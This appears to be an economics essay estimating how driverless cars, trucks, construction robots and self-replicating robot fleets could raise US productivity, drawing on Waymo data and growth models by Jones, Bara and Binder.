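Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the most advanced business based on mobile AI-powered robots. It provided 15 million rides in 2025 and more than 400,000 a week by February 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). It now operates in 15 American cities. In October it opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). The fleet has about 4,000 cars, and Waymo wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans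 to quintuple its fleet*).

Waymo's growth has been fast but uneven. Its weekly rides increased from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* suggested that it could reach a million by early 2026, but it reached less than half that. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses detailed figures published by California's regulator. Waymo provided a record 357,000 rides a week in the state in September 2026, up 50 percent in a year, but its rides for the third quarter were 3 percent below the second. It had paused freeway driving for more than two months.

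These cars save much more labour than a remotely operated home robot. Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car about four times per 100 rides in California. If each stop took two minutes, staff would spend eight minutes helping per 100 rides. Human drivers would spend 25 hours on the same rides at 15 minutes each, not counting time between passengers. Waymo also needs people to clean, charge and repair the cars.

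Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's cost per mile. Its Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and some smaller businesses, spent about $2.4 billion in the third quarter (revenue of $372 million plus a loss of $2.05 billion). Waymo's cars probably drove around 60 million miles that quarter, which works out to about $40 a mile. That figure includes research, expansion and the other businesses, so the cost per mile of running one more car is far lower.

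Empty driving has a large effect on the cost of a ride:

cost per passenger-mile = cost per mile driven ÷ share of miles with a passenger

Suppose each mile costs $1.00, including the car, electricity, cleaning, insurance and remote staff. In the second quarter of 2026, 58.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California had a passenger, so each mile with a passenger would cost $1.70. In the third quarter the share fell to 52.1 percent, which would raise the cost to $1.92. Hubbard suggests that the fleet grew faster than demand, or that cars were preparing to serve new areas. A human driver who costs $25 an hour and covers 15 miles in that time, including waiting, adds $1.67 to each mile driven. Removing the driver therefore saves a lot of money, but Waymo could lose much of that saving through idle cars and empty miles.

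A driverless ride can belong to any row of the first table. It replaces paid work if the passenger would otherwise have taken a taxi, is a new service if they would have stayed at home, and replaces unpaid driving if they would have driven their own car. In the last case, GDP rises by most of the fare although the passenger makes the same journey. Waymo's revenue would be $1.5 billion a year, or 0.005 percent of American GDP, even if it accounted for all of Other Bets' revenue. Five times as many cars might bring that to 0.025 percent.

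Safety could be a larger benefit than the saving on drivers. Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It found that the cars had three crashes with serious injuries, 95 percent fewer than the roughly 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. They also had 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury, though the reduction in rear-end collisions with injuries was smaller, at about half.

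The comparison adjusts for the parts of each city where Waymo drives, and Waymo publishes the data so that others can check it. But the match is imperfect. Waymo raised the human rate for minor injuries to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police. Its cars also drive only on urban roads that it has mapped in advance (Quartz 2026). And there is too little data to judge deaths. Americans have about 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, and at that rate one would expect only about three over this distance. None of these problems seems large enough to explain a 95 percent difference in serious crashes.

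Preventing crashes can lower GDP at first, since car repairs and hospital treatment count as output. The benefit appears in GDP only when the mechanics and nurses do other work, or when people who would have been injured keep their jobs.

### From first demonstrations to paid rides

Driverless cars took about 25 years to get from an impressive demonstration to a paid public service:

- 1995: A minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steers itself for about 98 percent of a drive across the United States, while researchers operate the pedals.
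- 2005: Five driverless vehicles finish a 132-mile desert race organised by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.
- 2009: Google starts the project that becomes Waymo.
- 2018: Waymo begins charging for rides, usually with a safety driver in the car.
- 2020: Waymo offers paid rides without a safety driver to the public in Phoenix.

Even then, the service stayed small for several years. In February 2023, Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles without a human driver, and its fleet now covers that distance in less than two days.

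Home robots could take less time to develop than driverless cars, because a robot that drops a shirt does no harm, whereas a car has to be extremely reliable before anyone can remove the driver. They also benefit from much better AI models than Google had for its cars in 2009. But a home robot needs dozens of skills in homes that all differ, while a car does one job on roads with standard markings and rules. Robots still fail most household tasks in broad tests, so a useful laundry robot might arrive long before one that can run a whole household.

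### Driverless trucks

Almost all the work driverless trucks would do is now paid work, so the earlier productivity formula applies directly. America has about 2 million drivers of heavy trucks. If each costs $75,000 a year, the total is $150 billion, or 0.5 percent of GDP. Replacing them all for free would add 0.05 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, half the threshold. The gain could be somewhat larger because federal rules limit a driver to 11 hours at the wheel per shift, while a driverless truck could run for 20 hours a day and spread its price over more miles.

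Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage than driverless taxis. Aurora Innovation started commercial deliveries without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. Motorways are simpler than city streets, but a loaded truck takes much longer to stop than a car, so its sensors have to detect hazards further ahead.

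### Construction

Construction is an attractive market for robots because its productivity has been poor. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2023) found that output per worker was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970. Errors in measuring building prices could explain some of the fall, but physical measures, such as the number of homes per worker, also showed no sign of healthy growth.

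The industry produces about 4.5 percent of American GDP, so raising its output per hour by 22 percent over ten years, or 2 percent a year, would be enough to reach the national threshold.

Construction is difficult for robots because the site changes from day to day. Unlike a robot in a car factory, where each car arrives in the same position, a construction robot has to move to the wall and find its exact position on an unfinished floor, among dust, cables and other workers.

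The American company Construction Robotics said its bricklaying robot, SAM100, could lay 3,000 bricks a day, compared with about 500 for a mason, but people still had to load it and tidy the mortar. The robot's advantage would shrink if, for example, it needed two attendants and took two days to set up at each wall.

| | 30,000-brick wall | 3,000-brick wall |
|---|---|---|
| Mason working by hand | 60 person-days | 6 person-days |
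| Robot with two-day setup | 24 person-days | 6 person-days |
| Robot with two-hour setup | 20.5 person-days | 2.5 person-days |

When setup takes two days, the robot saves 60 percent of the labour on the long wall and none on the short one. If learned control let the robot find its own position and start within two hours, the gain would be largest on small jobs, as with the custom car doors.

A bricklaying robot can reduce only a small part of the cost of a building. If bricklaying accounts for 4 percent of the cost and the robot halves that, the building becomes 2 percent cheaper. Substantial savings would require robots for many trades, or one robot that could do several of them. Faster bricklaying also won't get the building finished sooner if the bricklayers have to wait for the plumbers.

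Builders can avoid the changing conditions of a building site by making large parts in a factory, where conventional robots already work well. But a factory needs steady orders to cover its costs, and demand for buildings rises and falls sharply. Katerra, an American company that raised about $2 billion to build this way, went bankrupt in 2021.

Cheaper construction could also lead people to buy more building work, such as extensions and insulation that currently cost too much. It is less certain that more new homes would be built. Where planning rules limit how many homes builders can put up, lower building costs would mostly raise the price of land, so landowners would get much of the benefit.

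## Could this wave be larger than earlier ones?

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines and computers changed how people worked, but none changed that long-run rate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks AI could.

Another reason to doubt the historical pattern is that robots might build more robots. Steam engines and computers needed people to make them. If robots could do that work too, physical output might double every year or two instead of every few decades. But they would have to do nearly all the work in their own supply chain, and today's robots are reliable at only a few tasks.

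### The argument that past waves are a poor guide

The case for much faster growth has five premises:

1. AI makes mental work, such as programming, design and planning, very cheap.
2. Physical work then becomes the scarce input that limits how much the economy can produce.
3. Because physical work is scarce, its value rises, and so does the reward for automating it.
4. Better AI and higher rewards lead firms to hand physical work to robots.
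5. Robots do more and more of the work of building robots, so their number no longer depends on how many people are available.

AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the first premise is partly true today. Economic models support the next two. The last two are much less certain because they depend on what robots will be able to do.

### How cheap mental work runs into a bottleneck

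*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models an economy in which tasks complement each other. For example, a construction firm with unlimited free architects still needs people to pour concrete.

Suppose half of all spending goes on mental work and half on physical work. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. At an elasticity of 0.5, the value in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), output relative to today is:

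output = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ mental work + 0.5 ÷ physical work)

Both kinds of work start at 1. The table shows what happens if AI multiplies mental work while physical work stays the same.

| Mental work | Output | Physical work's share of spending | Value of an hour of physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 67% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 3.9 |
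| Unlimited | 2.00 | 100% | 4.0 |

Even unlimited mental work only doubles output. Almost all spending shifts to physical work, and an hour of it becomes four times as valuable. This shift is an example of Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967. Industries that improve quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of GDP, while those that improve slowly tend to grow. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", as Aghion and colleagues put it.

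Robots would matter more once mental work is nearly free. An extra 1 percent of physical work would then raise output by almost 1 percent, up from about 0.5 percent at first.

The limit on output depends heavily on the elasticity, which economists can't measure precisely. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a calculation by Jones in which replacing all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, raises GDP by only 19 percent. The model above gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2, but at an elasticity of two-thirds, output would quadruple. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, includes an example with the same two-thirds elasticity, where unlimited labour in just a third of tasks multiplies output by 2.25.

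The limit also rises if displaced office workers move to physical jobs. If all of them did, physical work would double and the maximum in the table would rise from two to four times today's output. But many would need years of training, and some could not do the work.

History gives some support to the bottleneck view. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that 87 percent of the growth in US total factor productivity since 1950 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks. The paper uses ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms automated each year, so the exact figure is uncertain.

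In one projection based on past automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In another scenario, where the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last tasks people do.

Bayesian Investor, in the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040 and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once general-purpose robots can do the tasks that hold everything else back. This is correct within the model, because if mental and physical work both increase tenfold, output increases tenfold at any elasticity. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The dispute is therefore largely about when robots will be able to do the remaining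 work.

### Higher physical wages would make robots pay sooner

Korinek and colleagues calculate how wages could change by 2030 if AI makes cognitive work cheaper. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Wages are then 11.5 percent lower in cognitive jobs, and 34 percent higher in all other jobs, than they would have been without AI. The effects are small in their modest scenario. The researchers assign no probability to either scenario.

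The model leaves out advances in robotics, so nothing in it prevents wages for physical work from rising. In practice, higher wages would make robots more attractive. At Agility's rental price, a Digit humanoid that runs two shifts and works at human speed costs about 1 percent less than a $26-an-hour worker. If that worker cost 34 percent more, or about $35 an hour, the saving would be 26 percent, even with no improvement in the robot. That is close to the 30 percent saving used in the earlier estimate of a 10-million-robot fleet. But Agility might raise its fee and keep some of the gain.

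### Moravec's paradox in a growth model

Robots might also take over physical work long after software has taken over mental work. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is fairly easy to make computers do logic but hard to give them the perception and movement that people manage without effort, which became known as Moravec's paradox.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds the idea to a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo. In Restrepo's model, computers can do any essential task given enough computing power, so labour's share of income eventually falls to zero. Bara assumes that physical tasks need far more computing than mental ones. Computers can take over a type of work when:

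available computing ≥ computing needed per human hour × hours of human work

In Bara's numerical example, mental work reaches that point after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. Two assumptions produce the whole gap. Physical work needs 10 million times as much computing per hour, and available computing grows by about 22 percent a year:

gap = ln(10,000,000) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 81 years

If computing power doubled every year, the gap would shrink to 23 years. If physical work also needed only 1,000 times as much computing, the gap would be 10 years. The estimates Bara cites allow a ratio from 100 to 10 million, and the example uses the top of that range.

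The dates mean little because the example has only half a million full-time workers and treats 10²² operations as a year's supply of computing, but Bara elsewhere gives that number as the world's capacity per second. Warehouse robots already pick goods at close to human speed, so the gap must be much smaller for some physical tasks.

Computing is also only one of the obstacles to physical automation. The model leaves out others, such as robot hands that wear out, batteries that run down and factories that take years to build. Bara's more general point is more convincing: if even one essential physical task resists automation, people who can do it keep a share of income however cheap computing becomes.

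### Robots that build robots

How fast robots could multiply depends on how much work goes into each new one, including the parts, the materials and the factories behind it. If robots do all of that work and nobody consumes any of the output, then:

growth rate = hours a robot works per year ÷ hours needed to make one more robot with its share of factories − share of robots and factories that wear out each year

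doubling time = 0.69 ÷ growth rate

Suppose a robot works 6,000 hours a year at human speed and a tenth of all equipment wears out each year. Suppose also that assembling one robot takes 100 hours of labor, about what Agility's factory would need if it made its target of 10,000 robots a year with 500 staff. Parts and materials take another 900 hours. Each robot also needs machines, buildings, mines and power stations that take 8,000 hours of labor to build. At $30 an hour, that labor is worth $240,000.

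| Assembly (hours) | Parts and materials (hours) | Factories, mines and power (hours) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 0 | 6 weeks |
| 100 | 900 | 8,000 | 1.2 years |
| 0 | 900 | 8,000 | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 8,000 | 3.0 years |
| 100 | 900 | 16,000 | 2.7 years |

As the first row shows, some forecasts are so extreme because they compare a robot's price with the value of its work and leave out the factory it would work in. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that a $100,000 humanoid could return 200 percent of its price a year and pay for itself in under six months. It concludes that the number of robots could double within months, at least at first. But once existing factories are full, new robots need new workplaces.

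Eliminating assembly work altogether hardly changes the doubling time, because assembly is a small part of the total. Robots that build power stations and make machine tools would matter much more than robots that assemble other robots.

### Binder's estimate of a one-year doubling time

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives one of the most detailed versions of the fast-growth case. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, starts from US government tables that record purchases among about 400 industries. Binder then adds the equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out, and calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself.

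Part 1 of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* introduces the obstacles one at a time. The table gives the results for factories that run around the clock.

| Assumptions, added in turn | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Industry has to build the robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy cost more | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
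| New buildings and equipment take time to become useful | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

These rates refer to physical output. Binder doesn't convert them into GDP, because prices would change too much for the conversion to mean anything.

Today's economy could not immediately grow this fast, because it makes too few of the goods used to produce other goods. Machinery would have to rise from 1 percent of output to 17 percent. Part 2 of the series finds that energy production, the slowest essential industry to expand, would take about four years to double and roughly two more to double again. There would be tens of millions of robots within a few years.

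The estimate is conservative about technology because it assumes current production methods and no new inventions beyond those needed to replace workers. In Part 3, where firms can adapt their methods to robots, the estimated doubling times are four to eight months.

Binder is much less cautious about robots, assuming that AI can already do every job in production and that a $30,000 robot running day and night can do at least the work of one person. The Digit robot costs $200,000, and it may take two to match one worker. Raising the cost of robots and computing tenfold still gives a doubling time of about 1.5 years, so the result depends more on the assumption that robots can do all the work than on their price.

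Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, since some remote jobs demand spatial reasoning and real-time control. General-purpose language models have occasionally succeeded in recent robot tests, which supports the argument, but this is very different from running a steelworks without people.

### Objections and replies

**Unautomated tasks.** If people still have to do one task in 20, those tasks could limit output. Binder replies that workers freed from the other 19 could all move to the remaining one, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works only if they can learn the job and live near it. Former shop assistants, for example, would need several years of training before they could repair high-voltage equipment.

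**Existing automation.** Factories already use robots to make robots, yet the world's stock of industrial robots takes eight years to double. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that plants making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 production staff, or only 8 to 25 hours of work per robot. Replacing those people would therefore save little. The counterargument is that most of the labour is further up the supply chain. Workers receive about 60 percent of US national income, which suggests that much of the cost of parts, materials and buildings is ultimately labour too.

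Faster growth would use up the best ores sooner. Binder replies that mining is only about 1 percent of output, and expects the extra equipment needed for metals to slow growth by just 0.02 a year. Oil is a larger problem, because building an economy four times today's size would use up most of the reserves. Supply also can't respond quickly to high prices, because new mines often take more than ten years to go from discovery to production, far longer than the delays in Binder's model.

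Humanoids need precision gears called reducers at their joints. Denain and Rivière calculate that if robot makers bought the entire world supply, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. But reducers don't require the extreme precision of computer chips, and Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière think supply could support 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. Chip supply is harder to assess. In a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one commenter argued that advanced chip production might be too complex to double every year. Binder doubted this because chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but had not studied the question in detail.

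**Energy.** Replacing fossil fuels would lower Binder's growth rate from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar panels and batteries. The solar figure assumes only four hours of storage, which Binder agrees is not enough for a reliable supply. More storage would slow growth further, but even at half the solar rate, the doubling time would be about three years.

**Permits.** Denain and Rivière report that a new factory can take six to nine months in China but usually more than two years in the West. Binder expects regulation to delay growth but not stop it, because any country that allowed robots would become much richer than its rivals. That seems plausible over several decades, but over ten years, a delay of a few years could mean missing the productivity threshold. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections and finds most of them unlikely to be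 decisive, but lists the strength of regulation among the main open questions.

Demand could limit growth, since people may not want twice as many goods every year. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for at least three doublings. After that, growth at the same pace would need new kinds of demand, such as an arms race, which would do little for living standards.

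*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) points out that automation can reduce the wages that workers would otherwise save and invest. Growth can fund itself only once machines earn enough to cover the cost of adding more. By the earlier payback estimates, a Digit robot working one shift would wear out before earning enough to replace it, while one working 120 hours a week at human speed could earn enough to buy several more.

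**Diminishing returns.** The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that models of explosive growth rely on a narrow assumption, since growth eventually slows if each addition to the stock of machines yields even slightly less than the one before. But the slowdown could take a long time. If a tenfold increase in machines raised output only eightfold, the growth rate would fall by about a fifth over that expansion.

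Several of these objections could add years to the first doubling, but none shows that rapid growth is physically impossible once robots can do all the work. The main uncertainty is still whether robots will become capable and reliable enough, and the evidence so far covers only a small part of what Binder's calculation requires.

### About seven doublings to a fleet of 10 million

Growth rates vary widely by type of robot. The stock of industrial robots grew by 9 percent in 2025. Humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 were about four to five times those of a year earlier, but from a tiny base. Denain and Rivière consider that pace an unreliable guide because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. They trust the figures for four-legged robots more. Production of those robots has been doubling every 10 months.

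The table shows how far annual humanoid shipments would have to grow before 10 million were in use. It starts from 50,000 shipped in 2026, in line with Counterpoint's forecast, and uses an assumed lifespan of five years for each robot.

| Growth in annual shipments | Doublings needed | Fleet reaches 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold every year | 7.2 | 2030 |
| Double every year | 6.7 | 2033 |
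| Double every two years | 6.2 | 2039 |
| 9 percent a year | 5.6 | 2071 |

Slower growth needs slightly fewer doublings because the fleet has more time to build up.

Seven doublings in a row are unusual but have happened before. Worldwide sales of electric cars rose from roughly 50,000 in 2011 to about 6.6 million in 2021, which is seven doublings in ten years. At that pace, the humanoid fleet would reach 10 million around 2036. Denain and Rivière report that American output of fighter planes grew even faster during the Second World War, at 2.8-fold a year, but the government was the buyer and could order car factories to switch to making weapons.

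Electric cars also had an advantage that humanoids lack, because they did a job for which people already bought cars. Only about 18 percent of humanoids currently go to factories and warehouses. If that share doesn't rise, reaching 10 million working humanoids would take about 2.5 more doublings, which delays the date from 2033 to 2036 even if shipments double every year. All 10 million would also have to be in the United States. If the country received a quarter of the world's working humanoids, reaching 10 million there would take another two doublings, until 2038.

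Arms and wheeled robots with learned control would also count towards the 10 million, which could shorten the wait. But if industrial robots last 12 years, sustaining 10 million of them in the United States would take about 830,000 installations a year, about 22 times the 38,500 installed in 2025. Installations would take 40 years to reach that level at the 8 percent annual growth that the International Federation of Robotics forecasts for the world.
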